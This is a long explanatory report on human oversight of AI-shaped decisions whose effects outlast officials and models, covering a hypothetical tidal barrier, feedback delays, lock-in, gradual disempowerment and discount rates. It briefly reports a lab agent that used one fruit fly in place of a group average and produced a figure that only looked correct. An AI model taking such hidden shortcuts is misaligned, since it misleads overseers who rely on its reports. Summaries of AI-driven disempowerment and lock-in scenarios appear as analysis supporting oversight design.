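# Overseeing AI decisions whose consequences outlast the overseers' careers

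## Why ordinary oversight fails when results take decades

Overseeing an AI system means checking its decisions and stepping in when one is wrong. An overseer is a person or body with the authority and information to approve, correct or stop those decisions, such as a senior radiologist who audits a scan-reading program or a regulator responsible for a power grid. Most oversight methods rely on the overseer learning fairly soon how a decision turned out. But the results of decisions about flood defences, pension portfolios or the rules of a new institution can take decades to appear. By then, the people who approved the decision have usually left their jobs, and the AI model that made or shaped it is no longer in use.

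A decision's *consequence horizon* is the time over which its important effects unfold. Its *feedback delay* is the time until the first evidence that shows whether it was good. An overseer's *tenure* is the time they stay in the post. A decision can have a long horizon and a short delay. For example, a missed brain haemorrhage can affect a patient for life, but the hospital may find the mistake within a day. Oversight becomes difficult when the feedback delay is longer than the overseer's tenure.

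### What an overseer does

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. It models oversight as a control loop in which overseers monitor the system, assess the risk, decide whether to act, intervene, and then adjust according to what the intervention did. The loop needs information about what the system is doing, judgement about whether that is acceptable, authority to intervene, and correction from results. Correction means that someone who can repair a decision, or at least decide better next time, learns how it turned out.

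Other writers list different requirements for oversight. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study of AI agents in a biology laboratory, lists knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists usable evidence, time to assess it, authority, and a means of changing the outcome, and treats approval without these as largely a formality. Both lists include timing, and *Who Can Say No?* (2026) makes it a separate condition, requiring that people inside and outside an organisation be able to use their powers while the outcome can still change.

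A long delay between a decision and its results leaves most of an overseer's ordinary powers intact at the time of approval. The overseer of a flood barrier can still read the plans, question the engineers and refuse to approve. But the delay prevents the overseer from using results to correct mistakes. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, regard the ability to detect failures as the one thing all oversight needs, and they list late detection and irreversible harm among the ways after-the-fact review fails. Both may occur if a barrier is too low, since the first clear evidence could be a flooded city.

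Judgement also weakens, because people develop it largely by seeing results. *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff* summarises two conditions that the psychologists Kahneman and Klein set for trusting an expert's intuition: the environment must be regular enough to predict, and the expert must have had the chance to learn its regularities from timely, reliable feedback. Doctors and firefighters mostly meet both conditions. An official who approves one barrier in a career has no such chance to learn, though engineering models and barriers elsewhere partly make up for this.

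Current frameworks for overseeing AI mostly deal with periods much shorter than decades. Gaube and colleagues apply theirs to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics, and their example of longer-term oversight uses data from days or weeks.

### The tidal barrier

A hypothetical case shows how poorly ordinary oversight suits decisions whose results take decades. An AI planner compares ways of protecting a low-lying city from the sea and picks a tidal barrier that will cost £2bn and last 100 years. An official approves the choice, and officials in that post serve five years on average. Only a severe storm can test whether the barrier is good enough, and the chance of one is 2% a year.

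If the years are independent of each other, the chance that *n* years pass without a test is 0.98ⁿ. An official who serves five years therefore has about a 90% chance of leaving before any test (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904). Variation in tenure barely changes this. If one official in five left each year, the chance would be about 91%. About 55% of 30-year careers in flood defence pass without a test (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.545). The average wait for a test is 50 years, and there is a 13% chance that the barrier reaches the end of its life untested.

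The 2% is a simplification, since rising seas would probably increase it over the century. Even at 4%, an official who serves five years would have an 82% chance of leaving before a storm tests the barrier. The calculation also starts when the barrier is ready to face a storm, whereas the official signs years earlier, before construction. A storm would show whether this barrier held, but people could still argue about whether a cheaper one would have held as well, or whether the £2bn would have protected more people somewhere else.

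### Officials leave, and models leave sooner

A five-year tenure may be a generous assumption. The UK's Ministry of Defence (2025) told Parliament that the officials responsible for its major programmes had averaged 2.1 years in post in 2024/25, and between 0.5 and 1.9 years in each of the previous nine years. The ministry noted that programmes joining or leaving the list affect these averages. Still, an official with a tenure of 2.1 years would have a 96% chance of leaving before the barrier faced its storm. The Institute for Government observes in *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026) that such turnover damages institutional memory across the civil service.

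The AI model is usually in service for less time than its overseers are in their jobs. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists when the company withdraws its Claude models. Counting from the date in each model's name, Claude Opus 4.1 lasted 12 months, Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14, and the older Claude 3 Haiku lasted about 25. OpenAI will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, after 16 months, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o in January 2027, after about 29. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice. OpenAI promises at least six months for its generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires shorter notice.

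| Duration | Length | How many fit into 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of the barrier | 100 years | 1 |
| Tenure of an official in the example | 5 years | 20 |
| Average time in post, Ministry of Defence, 2024/25 | 2.1 years | about 48 |
| Time in service of the Anthropic and OpenAI models above | 12 to 29 months | about 40 to 100 |

Models may also be losing users faster than before. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 language models through more than 108,000 scientific papers that cited them. Each later release year was associated with a 23% shorter lifespan, defined as the time a model's use stays above half its peak. This measures popularity among scientists, not availability. The analysis leaves out models whose use was still rising, which could make recent models look shorter-lived than they are, although the pattern held in a check on the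 models' minimum age.

A developer can retire a model without deleting it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic commits to keeping the weights of its released models, the numbers that make up a trained model, for at least as long as the company exists. It withdraws access to older models because the cost of serving models grows with their number. So in 2060 the model that planned the barrier might still be in storage, with the flood authority unable to question it. An authority that runs a downloadable model on its own machines is better placed, provided it keeps the machines and people who understand them for that long.

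### When the result finally comes

Even if the storm arrives while somebody can still learn from it, experiments suggest that people learn poorly from late results. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had 26 people play a naval battle game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. Players divided five aircraft between the two tasks once a minute, for up to seven minutes, and had to judge from the outcome of the whole sequence what had gone wrong. They often failed to identify the decisions that had caused a bad result, and they tended to blame one of the advisers. A seven-minute game is very different from a flood barrier, but the barrier's history would contain far more decisions to review, and the reviewers would not have made most of them.

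*Decision-Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development* (2017), which used another simulation game, found that decision-makers responded poorly to delays between an action and its effect. Waiting for feedback and then adjusting works only when the delays are short; otherwise people have to act before the evidence arrives.

*Misspecified Beliefs about Time Lags* (2020) cites a more hopeful finding by Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman, that organisations learn slowly because they misjudge the delay, not because of the delay itself. The paper's example is the US state of Georgia, which reopened its economy in late April 2020. A month later its governor announced that hospitalisations had fallen by 30%, but cases surged from late June. Anyone who had allowed for the proper lag would have waited before drawing a conclusion. A flood authority knows that its storm may be 50 years away,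 so perhaps it would avoid this mistake, but patience helps only a learner who is still there at the end of the wait. In the paper's model, misjudging the lag does no lasting harm once behaviour settles down, but it can teach people the wrong lesson when behaviour keeps changing, as it surely would under twenty successive officials.

### Deciding, recommending and drafting

How much an overseer can do at the start depends on the AI system's role. If the system's output takes effect without anyone's approval, as when a program closes the barrier's gates by itself, the system *decides*. If it proposes an option and a person chooses, it *recommends*. If it writes a design, contract or rule that a person then edits and adopts, it *drafts*. The planner in the example recommends, because an official has to sign.

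In practice a recommendation can amount to a decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people made decisions after seeing an algorithm's score. Their decisions did not become more accurate, but they shifted towards the algorithm's pattern, including a wider racial disparity in some conditions. Manheim and Homewood warn of systems that include a person only as a formality. The official who doubts the planner's barrier is in an even weaker position than the people in that experiment, because there is no record of the planner's earlier barriers to check its advice against.

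*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also distinguishes three roles for human overseers. A person *in the loop* approves each decision, a person *on the loop* watches and handles exceptions, and a person *over the loop* sets objectives and reviews performance in bulk. For a single barrier with a feedback delay of decades, oversight depends almost entirely on approval, because there is no stream of results to watch or review in bulk.

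It can also be hard to tell whether the model's advice caused an outcome. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the action a model recommends may differ from the one people approve, which may differ from the one they carry out, so nobody can attribute a delayed outcome to the model alone. If the barrier fails in its fortieth year, the cause might be the planner's choice, but it might equally be an official's budget cut or ten years of neglected maintenance.

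### Three problems that people run together

Complaints about long-term decisions often mix three problems: nobody can know the result yet, everyone who made the decision has left, and the people affected had no say in it. Each problem can occur without the other two.

A young worker who votes for the trustees of a pension fund has a say in how it invests, and the trustees may well stay for years, but no one can say how the portfolio will have done in four decades. An official might approve a bypass and change jobs six months later. If the road floods the next winter, the result is clear and the residents had their say at the planning inquiry, but there may be nobody left to answer for the decision. A town might build a wall that sends floodwater into the neighbouring town within the year. Everyone can see the result and the mayor is still in office, but the neighbours never had a vote.

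The tidal barrier has all three problems, and a remedy for one does little for the others. A perfect simulation of the coming century's storms would show the official today whether the barrier is high enough, but it would not keep that official in the post or give anyone born in 2090 a say. A permanent flood authority would keep someone answerable, but it would not find out any sooner whether the barrier was high enough. Board seats for people who speak for future residents would give those residents some say, but would not make the storm easier to foresee.

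### What AI adds

This problem is older than AI. Engineers have long chosen sea walls whose first real test came after they had retired. AI makes the problem worse in a few ways, including the rapid replacement of models.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that the number of decisions can also undermine direct review, because people approve things without enough context to judge them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about agents that work at superhuman speed and scale. A proposal for a £2bn flood barrier will get a careful reading whoever makes it, but hundreds of smaller choices about drains, embankments and building plots may not, and some of those will last as long as the barrier.

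Many authorities may also consult copies of the same model. If thirty coastal cities did so, they could all make the same mistake, whereas their own engineers would make somewhat different ones. But sharing a model could also let the authorities learn from each other much sooner than any of them could alone. If storms struck independently, the chance that at least one of the thirty barriers was tested within five years would be about 95%. The authorities would have to pool their results, and the other twenty-nine barriers would already have been built.

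It is also hard to find out afterwards why the system chose as it did. Passi and Singh describe a case in which researchers asked five cooperating agents a simple question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer it. Asking a model to explain itself later is a poor substitute for reading such a log, because the explanation may be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

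A correct answer can also hide bad reasoning. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, an agent was supposed to average the movements of a group of fruit flies. It used one fly to stand for the whole group, and by luck its figure fell within the permitted margin. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong", and the team discovered the shortcut only by going through the agent's steps. The team had a correct figure to compare with the agent's answer, but the official who reviews the barrier has only the planner's steps and needs to examine them before construction starts.

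## Sorting AI decisions by how long they last and how hard they are to undo

Nobody can check every drain as closely as a £2bn barrier, so the first step is to find the few decisions that need such attention. Most decisions do not need it. For example, if an AI system schedules pump maintenance badly, pumps break down within months and their operators change the schedule.

### What AI systems were doing in 2025 and 2026

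In most documented cases, as in nuclear licensing, AI prepares material and a person makes the decision. Microsoft and the Idaho National Laboratory announced in July 2025 that they would use AI to compile the engineering and safety reports in permit applications, according to Cyprus Mail's *Microsoft, US national lab tap AI to speed up nuclear power permitting* (2025). Nuclear Engineering International reported that the tool does no analysis of its own and that people verify what it assembles. The US Department of Energy (2026) later described a test in which another tool, Everstar's Gordian, converted a safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into 208 pages of licence application in one day, a job that usually takes a team four to six weeks. Gordian also listed missing information, and an expert then checked the document. The department praises the quality but gives no error rate.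 The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still decides whether to license a reactor, and its operating licences run for up to 40 years before renewal.

PJM, which runs the electricity grid in all or part of 13 US states, wants AI to speed up its reviews of power plants waiting to connect. When PJM (2025) announced the project with Google and Tapestry, a grid-software venture of Google's parent company, it still had to process 67 of the about 200 gigawatts of proposed plants in its transition to new rules. Google's *Our investment in AI-powered solutions for the electric grid* describes tools that would check the data in applications and merge dozens of databases into one model of the network. PJM's staff still do the planning, and the results last for decades because later plants and lines depend on where earlier ones were built. The backlog has already shrunk, but PJM credits other automation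 and extra staff in its annual report for 2025.

Norway's $2.1 trillion sovereign wealth fund uses language models to screen every company it owns (Chief Investment Officer, *World's Largest Sovereign Wealth Fund Embeds AI Into Portfolio Management*). About half of the 700 people who manage the fund write their own tools with Anthropic's Claude, mostly to gather information, but people still make the investment decisions. Cyprus Mail's *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions* (2026) reports that the fund will eventually let AI make some investment decisions under supervision, but not while the tools make errors. The fund can sell most holdings quickly, but its strategy has a much longer horizon. Its manager, Norges Bank Investment Management (2026), describes the fund as "built to last for generations".

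The examples from land-use planning and lawmaking rest more on announcements than on track records. In June 2025 the UK government presented Extract, a tool built on Google's Gemini model that turns old planning maps and paper records into digital data. The government said Extract took 40 seconds to process a record that would take a planner an hour or two. Councils still decide what people may build, and a house on a flood plain may stand for a century. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates cabinet approved an office that would use AI to help draft and amend laws. The country's leaders still enact the laws, which stay in force until they are repealed.

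An authority should sort uses of AI by the decision that the output feeds into, because AI itself makes almost none of the decisions here. Gordian drafts a licence application in a day, but a regulator who relies on a real application may be approving 40 years of operation.

### Five tests

An overseer can sort decisions by answering five questions.

1. How long is the consequence horizon? One workable measure is the year by which nine-tenths of the foreseeable benefits and harms will have occurred, before applying any discount rate. If the barrier protects the city equally well in each of its 100 years, that is year 90.
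2. How long is the feedback delay, and will the overseer still be in post at the end of it? For the barrier, the official probably will not.
3. What would it cost to undo the decision, and how quickly does that cost rise?
4. How many people does the decision affect, and how much could they lose if it is wrong?
5. Are copies of the same model making the same choice in other places?

The cost of undoing a decision should include the cost of undoing whatever other people have since built on it. Before anyone signs a construction contract, dropping the barrier wastes only the design work. Once the barrier is built, switching to a different defence means paying for a second one. The cost therefore tends to rise while the evidence is still coming in, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. In the extreme case, called *lock-in*, undoing the decision has become impossible or too expensive to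 attempt.

Copies matter because institutions that share a model may fail together, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out. Suppose each of the thirty coastal cities has a 5% chance of building its barrier too low. On average, one or two cities will build too low, whether they employ separate engineers or share a model. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that ten or more build too low is about one in a million. If all thirty copy one model's estimate, there is a 5% chance that every barrier is too low, and a national relief fund that could rebuild two cities could not rebuild them all. Real cities would fall between these cases, since separate engineers learn from the same textbooks and a shared model would still receive local data.

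Adding the five answers up into one score would hide how they interact. A decision deserves special treatment if feedback on it will be slow, it will be hard to undo, and enough is at stake. If feedback will be slow but the decision will stay easy to undo, the authority can put less effort into the approval, provided that someone keeps watching for late evidence. When copies of one model make similar decisions in many places, someone has to judge the combined stakes. A single city can't do that, so the job probably falls to a national regulator.

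### A bond, a barrier and a pension formula

Suppose a pension fund follows an AI system's advice and buys £50m of ten-year government bonds. The market prices the bonds every day, and the fund could sell them tomorrow at a dealing cost of perhaps £25,000. Ordinary oversight is enough unless many funds rely on the same model and all try to sell at once. The price then drops, and selling becomes expensive for all of them. The same problem arose without AI in September 2022, when British pension funds with similar hedging strategies had to sell government bonds together and the Bank of England stepped in to buy.

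The barrier needs special treatment by every criterion. A pension formula is harder to classify. Suppose an AI system drafts the clause that sets how fast state pensions rise, and parliament passes it with a wording error that makes pensions grow half a percentage point a year faster than anyone intended. After five years they are about 2.5% too high (1.005⁵ ≈ 1.025), which is easy to miss among changes in wages, prices and the number of pensioners. After forty years they are 22% too high (1.005⁴⁰ ≈ 1.221).

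Parliament could repeal the clause in an afternoon, and in the first year few people would object. Forty years later, millions of people have planned their retirement around it. The legal procedure is the same, but repeal has become politically harder every year.

| Test | £50m bond purchase | Tidal barrier | Pension formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence horizon | Up to 10 years | 100 years | About 70 years for someone who starts work at 20 |
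| Feedback delay | A day for the price | 50 years on average | Several years, because the error starts small |
| Cost of undoing | About £25,000 | A second defence, perhaps another £2bn | Low at first, then higher every year |
| Scale | One fund | One city | A whole country |
| Copies | Other funds may trade alike | Other cities may build alike | Other parliaments may adopt the same clause |
| Treatment | Ordinary oversight | Special review before the contract | Special review before the vote and in the early years |

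### How small decisions add up to lock-in

Lock-in can also result from many small decisions. Once the barrier is up, a council might use an AI system to assess building applications, and the system might recommend 400 new homes a year on the land behind it. Each recommendation looks sound, since the barrier makes the land safer, and the council can always refuse the next one. After 20 years there are 8,000 more homes on low ground, and the city can no longer consider giving some of that land back to the sea. Applying the five tests to each application separately would not have revealed this.

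Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a similar process across a whole society, which they call *gradual disempowerment*. According to the summary in *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), AI systems become more capable than human experts in many connected fields, and people slowly lose influence over the institutions that depend on them. Human labour becomes unnecessary, AI-generated material transforms culture, and the state works efficiently without democratic participation, all without anyone having to seize power.

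*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a chain of steps that could also occur inside a single authority. AI systems direct resources to whatever attracts attention, which makes human deliberation look slow and expensive. The institution then deliberates less and delegates more. Its staff lose the skills they no longer use, until they cannot contest what the system does. This is conjecture, because the paper concerns governance around 2049. But a flood authority could look for the early steps now, for instance by checking every year whether its engineers can still design an embankment without the model.

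People can rely on a model without losing control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use language models, treats deference as a problem only when it has effects such as distorting a person's picture of reality or leading them to value judgements that are not really their own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly argues that in institutions, people who delegate may keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the system, and bodies that can change the arrangement.

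*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises several objections to the larger claim. Even if human work loses its value, some people will own capital and governments can tax AI systems' earnings, so a few people are more likely to end up with most of the power. Those few would have strong reasons to keep control and, if developers had solved alignment, truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were losing it. The author guesses that everyone losing power despite technically aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Handing decisions to well-aligned AI might even be an improvement, and a slow process would give people time to respond. Jedlička also expects people to respond, and criticises the gradual scenarios for including feedback that makes matters worse but leaving out the resistance and conflict that would slow the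 process.

These are good reasons to doubt that humanity as a whole will drift out of control, but they are less reassuring for a flood authority. An AI system can do exactly what a ministry wants and still serve the public badly, because the ministry's interests only partly match the public's. People can respond to drift in time only if somebody notices it, which is difficult when each official sees just five years of it.

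*AGI and Lock-In*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, describes a much more extreme kind of lock-in. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the intellectual work people do) could keep an institution's goals unchanged for millions or even trillions of years. The institution would store a detailed record of its goals in many digital copies, correct errors by comparing them, and rely on AI systems to carry the goals out. It would first need the backing of a large share of the world's economic and military power.

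Robin Hanson disputes a closely related thesis in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Hanson argues that immortality does not make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values change, and software "consistently rots". Error correction could preserve the record of a goal, which would answer part of this objection, but it is less clear that AI systems would keep interpreting the record the same way as the world changed. *Weak point in "most important century"*, part of a blog series that relies on lock-in, calls the series' main discussion of the idea "pretty hand-wavy".

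MacAskill accepts that preventing a worse lock-in may require locking in some institutions. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to do this could itself freeze values in place, which is a fair warning to anyone designing a permanent oversight body. The cases of the barrier and the pension formula do not depend on who is right, because a sixty-year lock-in is long enough to outlast everyone who approved them.

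### Does every decision last for ever?

In a sense, all decisions have endless effects. A new bus timetable changes who meets whom, and therefore which children and grandchildren are born. If all such effects count, the timetable has as long a horizon as the barrier, and sorting decisions by horizon looks arbitrary.

An overseer can use an effect to choose between options only if someone can foresee it and it differs between them. Two timetables may lead to different children being born, but nobody has grounds for thinking that one group will do more good than the other, so their lives give no reason to prefer either timetable. By contrast, engineers can estimate today how much more likely floods become if a barrier is half a metre too low.

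Even so, people can only dimly foresee how the barrier will influence where the city grows over the next two centuries. The nine-tenths cut-off is also just a convention, but its exact value will seldom matter. Replacing the barrier would cost about 80,000 times as much as selling the bonds, so a somewhat higher or lower cut-off would not put them in the same group.

### How sorting goes wrong

The easiest way to avoid a threshold is to split the project. If special review starts at £50m, the authority could avoid it by building a £2bn barrier through 45 contracts of about £44m each. In 1999, in a case the European Commission brought against Ireland, the European Court of Justice ruled that member states must not let developers escape environmental assessment by splitting projects up. Irish law had exempted some projects below a certain size from assessment without considering their combined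 effect.

AI may split a large decision into small ones without anyone intending it. Software agents commonly break up large tasks, so a log of their work might contain hundreds of minor choices about pipes and plots and nothing that looks like a major decision. An authority can guard against this by adding together all the choices that depend on the same structure or serve the same purpose, and applying the tests to the total. If it reviewed development behind the barrier after every 1,000 homes, the first review would come halfway through the third year, long before the 8,000th home was built.

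Thresholds set in money also miss rules such as a pension formula, which parliament can adopt for almost nothing. If the planner that recommends the barrier also estimates the cost of undoing it, one mistake can distort both the recommendation and how the decision is sorted, so a person or a different system should make that estimate.

Flagging too much is a mistake as well. Suppose AI shapes 2,000 of the authority's decisions each year and 20 of them need special treatment. A screen that catches 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 10% of the rest sends reviewers 18 real cases and 198 false alarms. With only one real case in every twelve files, the reviewers will probably start to skim. Reducing the false alarms to 1% would leave about 38 files, nearly half of them real. But a stricter screen might also miss more real cases, and one missed barrier could cost far more than a year of wasted reviews.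 The authority could instead keep the broad screen and have someone spend an hour on each flagged file, checking only the feedback delay and the cost of undoing, then send those that still qualify to full review.

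## Setting the weight of distant costs and benefits

A full review of a long-lasting decision has to compare money spent now with harm avoided decades later. Most public bodies do this with a *discount rate*, the percentage by which a cost or benefit counts for less with each year of delay. A small change in this rate can reverse the conclusion even when everyone agrees about the engineering and the weather. If an AI planner picks its own rate, it has made much of the decision before the overseer sees any options.

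### How the rate can decide the matter

The *present value* of a future benefit is the sum today that counts as equal to it. At a discount rate *r*, £100 today counts the same as £100 × (1 + *r*) next year and £100 × (1 + *r*)² the year after. A benefit *B* that arrives in year *t* therefore has the present value

PV = *B* / (1 + *r*)ᵗ

The discount rate makes little difference over a few years but a large one over decades, because it compounds. Avoiding £1bn of flood damage in year 80 is worth £94m today at 3% and £4.5m at 7%. A city that used 7% would refuse to spend £5m now to prevent the damage.

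The tidal barrier passes or fails on the same choice. Suppose a severe storm would cause £4bn of damage without it. With a 2% chance of such a storm each year, the barrier prevents £80m of damage in an average year. Adding up the present values of 100 such years gives £2.53bn at 3% and £1.14bn at 7%. The barrier costs £2bn, so it is a good investment at 3% and a bad one at 7%, and it breaks even at about 3.9%. (This leaves out maintenance, construction time and any growth of the city.)

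Ignoring benefits after a cutoff date has much the same effect as using a very high discount rate. At an ordinary rate of 3%, the first 30 years of benefits are worth £1.57bn, so a planner that counted only those years would reject the barrier.

Changing the discount rate can also change a headline figure when nothing else has changed. Under a treaty over the Chagos Islands, the UK pays Mauritius an average of about £101m a year in today's money over 99 years. In September 2026, after the UK government announced a lower discount rate, an opposition MP asked how this affected the cost. The minister replied, in UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026), that the payments were the same and only the rate in the present-value calculation had changed. Level payments of that size would total £10bn. Their present value would be about £2.9bn under the UK's old rates and £3.3bn under the lower rates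 proposed by an independent review.

### The Ramsey rule, term by term

Most governments that set a discount rate from principle start from a formula that goes back to a 1928 paper by Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician. The formula gives less weight to a later pound for two reasons. People may care less about later wellbeing, and later people will probably be richer, so an extra pound will do less for them.

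The first reason is represented by δ (delta), the *pure rate of time preference*. Wellbeing in year *t* counts 1/(1 + δ)ᵗ as much as the same wellbeing today. The wellbeing of someone alive in year 80 therefore counts 67% as much as that of an equally well-off person today if δ is 0.5%, and 30% as much if δ is 1.5%.

The second reason depends on two numbers: *g*, the yearly growth of consumption per person, and μ (mu), which measures how quickly an extra pound loses its value as people get richer. An extra pound adds wellbeing in proportion to *c* to the power −μ, where *c* is the person's consumption. If one person consumes twice as much as another, an extra pound does them half as much good when μ = 1, and about 42% as much when μ = 1.25.

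By year *t*, consumption has grown by a factor of (1 + *g*)ᵗ. An extra pound then adds only (1 + *g*)^(−μ*t*) as much wellbeing as a pound today, and time preference shrinks this by a further (1 + δ)ᵗ. Setting the combined weight equal to 1/(1 + *r*)ᵗ and taking the *t*-th root gives

1 + *r* = (1 + δ)(1 + *g*)^μ

For small percentages, this is approximately the Ramsey rule, *r* = δ + μ*g*. The UK adds a risk term, *L*. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), produced independently for the finance ministry, HM Treasury, proposed new values for most of the terms.

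| Term | Previous UK value | Recommended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, δ | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Falling value of an extra pound, μ | 1 | 1.25 |
| Growth of consumption per person, *g* | 2% | 1.5% |
| Adjustment for rare economic disasters | none | −0.5% |
| Adjustment to fit other evidence | none | +0.125% |
| Risk, *L* | 1% | 1% |
| Total for the first 30 years | 3.5% | 3% |

The old growth figure was an average for 1949 to 1999, and growth has since slowed. The disaster adjustment reflects the chance that the future will be much poorer than expected, which makes money set aside for it more valuable. Freeman and Groom warn against taking the formula literally. They settled on 2% after checking the formula's result of 1.875%, before risk, against a survey, other countries' guidance and the yields on inflation-linked government bonds, which ranged from 1.7% to 2.2%.

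*L* stayed at 1%, but its meaning changed. It used to cover an unspecified mixture of catastrophe, death and obsolescence. It now reflects that most public projects yield the most when the whole country is prosperous and people need the money least.

### Why uncertainty argues for falling rates

The right discount rate for the 2080s depends on how fast the economy grows then, which nobody knows. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 1998 that this uncertainty is a reason to use lower rates for later years.

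Suppose the right discount rate for the coming centuries is either 1% or 7%, with equal probability. A benefit of £1bn in year 80 is worth £451m today if the rate turns out to be 1% and £4.5m if it turns out to be 7%. The right value to use is the average of these, £228m. A single rate of 1.9% would give the same answer, whereas the average of the two rates, 4%, would give only £43m. The equivalent single rate is 3.5% for a benefit 10 years away and 1.4% for one 200 years away. It falls with time because the present value at 7% shrinks to almost nothing, so the present value at 1% increasingly determines the average.

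The equivalent discount rate falls with time only if uncertainty about the rate persists. If the rate switched between 1% and 7% at random every year, high and low years would average out and the equivalent rate would stay at 3.9% forever. In 2004 Christian Gollier pointed out another problem, that averaging future values instead of present values makes the equivalent rate rise with time. He and Weitzman later reconciled the two methods by accounting for how much people would value the money in each possible future, and the equivalent rate again fell with time.

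How far the discount rate should fall over time is an empirical question. Freeman and Groom examined UK consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found that its ordinary fluctuations were too small and brief to justify much of a decline. A stronger reason for a decline is that growth might settle at a permanently lower level. Many of their survey respondents expected growth to drop from 1.5% to 1% over the next century. On this basis, they recommend lowering the rate by 0.75 percentage points over 100 years. The previous UK schedule, which relied on old US interest-rate data, fell by a full percentage point.

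Discount rates that fall with distance can also lead one overseer to reverse another's decision. Suppose a scheme can deliver £100m in year 40 or £102.8m in year 41. Today's official applies a rate of 2.5% to those years and prefers to wait. An official who reconsiders the choice in year 15, when those dates are 25 and 26 years away, applies 3% and prefers the earlier payment, even though there is no new evidence about growth. An authority can avoid such reversals by setting a rate for each calendar year and changing it only when the evidence changes.

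### The rules in Britain and the United States

Until autumn 2026, HM Treasury used 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that, up to year 125. Freeman and Groom recommended 3%, 2.5% and 2.25% for the same periods. Each rate applies only to the years in its own band, so the calculation for year 80 uses all three:

1.03³⁰ × 1.025⁴⁵ × 1.0225⁵ ≈ 8.24

Dividing £1bn by 8.24 gives £121m, compared with £83m under the old schedule.

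For effects beyond 125 years, and for the largest and most complex projects, the review mainly recommends "explicit welfare analysis", in which analysts would work out how the project changes people's lives in different possible futures instead of applying a standard discount rate. Small errors in the rate compound so much over such periods that a standard schedule gives false precision. The review also advises valuing irreversible effects, including lock-in, with methods that put a price on keeping options open.

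For projects that affect several generations, Freeman and Groom want appraisals to show the undiscounted costs and benefits for each year, so that people can discuss fairness separately. The barrier's table would show a cost of £2bn at the start, then benefits of £80m a year for a century, £8bn in all. Readers could see that residents in year 90 gain as much as those in year 10 and pay none of the construction cost.

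The government acted quickly on the review. Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026) reported on 4 September that the Treasury would lower the rate. An update of 28 October added the change to HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), the official guide to appraising public projects. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, the Chancellor confirmed a headline rate of 3% in the Budget. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to revisit the rate every five years. Because they did not accept every recommendation, an authority should take the rates after year 30 from the current guidance, not the review.

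Whether the barrier counts as "social insurance" could matter more than the whole reform. Freeman and Groom propose much lower rates of 1.5%, 1% and 0.75% for this category, which covers projects that pay off mainly when the whole economy is in serious trouble. Their examples are pandemic preparedness and defences against the largest terrorist attacks. *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026), from the IFoA, the UK's professional body for actuaries, includes flood defences in the list. At the social insurance rates, the £1bn in year 80 would be worth £394m, more than three times its value under the standard schedule. The barrier probably does not qualify under the review's definition, because a flood in one city would not usually coincide with a national slump, though a storm surge that hit the whole coast might. The review leaves the decision to the Treasury, so neither the flood authority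 nor its AI planner should make it.

US policy has moved back toward higher discount rates. In 2023 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets the rules for federal cost-benefit analysis, adopted a central rate of 2%. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to rescind that guidance and restore the 2003 version, under which agencies should report results at both 3% and 7%. The 3% rate approximates how people trade present for future consumption, and the 7% rate approximates the pre-tax return on private investment. Agencies may also use a lower rate when a rule affects later generations.

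| Rate | £1bn of damage avoided in year 80 | 100 years of barrier benefits (cost: £2bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 7%, upper US rate | £4.5m | £1.14bn |
| UK schedule before autumn 2026 | £83m | £2.31bn |
| 3%, lower US rate | £94m | £2.53bn |
| Freeman and Groom, standard projects | £121m | £2.66bn |
| 2%, US central rate of 2023 | £205m | £3.45bn |
| Freeman and Groom, social insurance | £394m | £4.51bn |

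Freeman and Groom observe that governments often settle on different discount rates, even after careful consideration. An AI system trained on documents from many countries and decades will have encountered all these rates, so a request to "use the standard discount rate" does not specify which one to apply.

### Should later people count for less?

Most economists accept that a pound is worth less to richer people. The dispute is mainly over δ, which gives less weight to people's wellbeing merely because they live later.

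Ramsey himself called this practice "ethically indefensible". The philosopher Derek Parfit compared distance in time with distance in space. If someone leaves broken glass in a wood and a child steps on it, the injury is just as bad whether it happens tomorrow or in a hundred years. Parfit accepted that later effects may be less certain, or that later people may be richer, but thought that analysts should account for uncertainty and wealth directly. A discount rate used as a substitute will be wrong whenever these don't change steadily with time.

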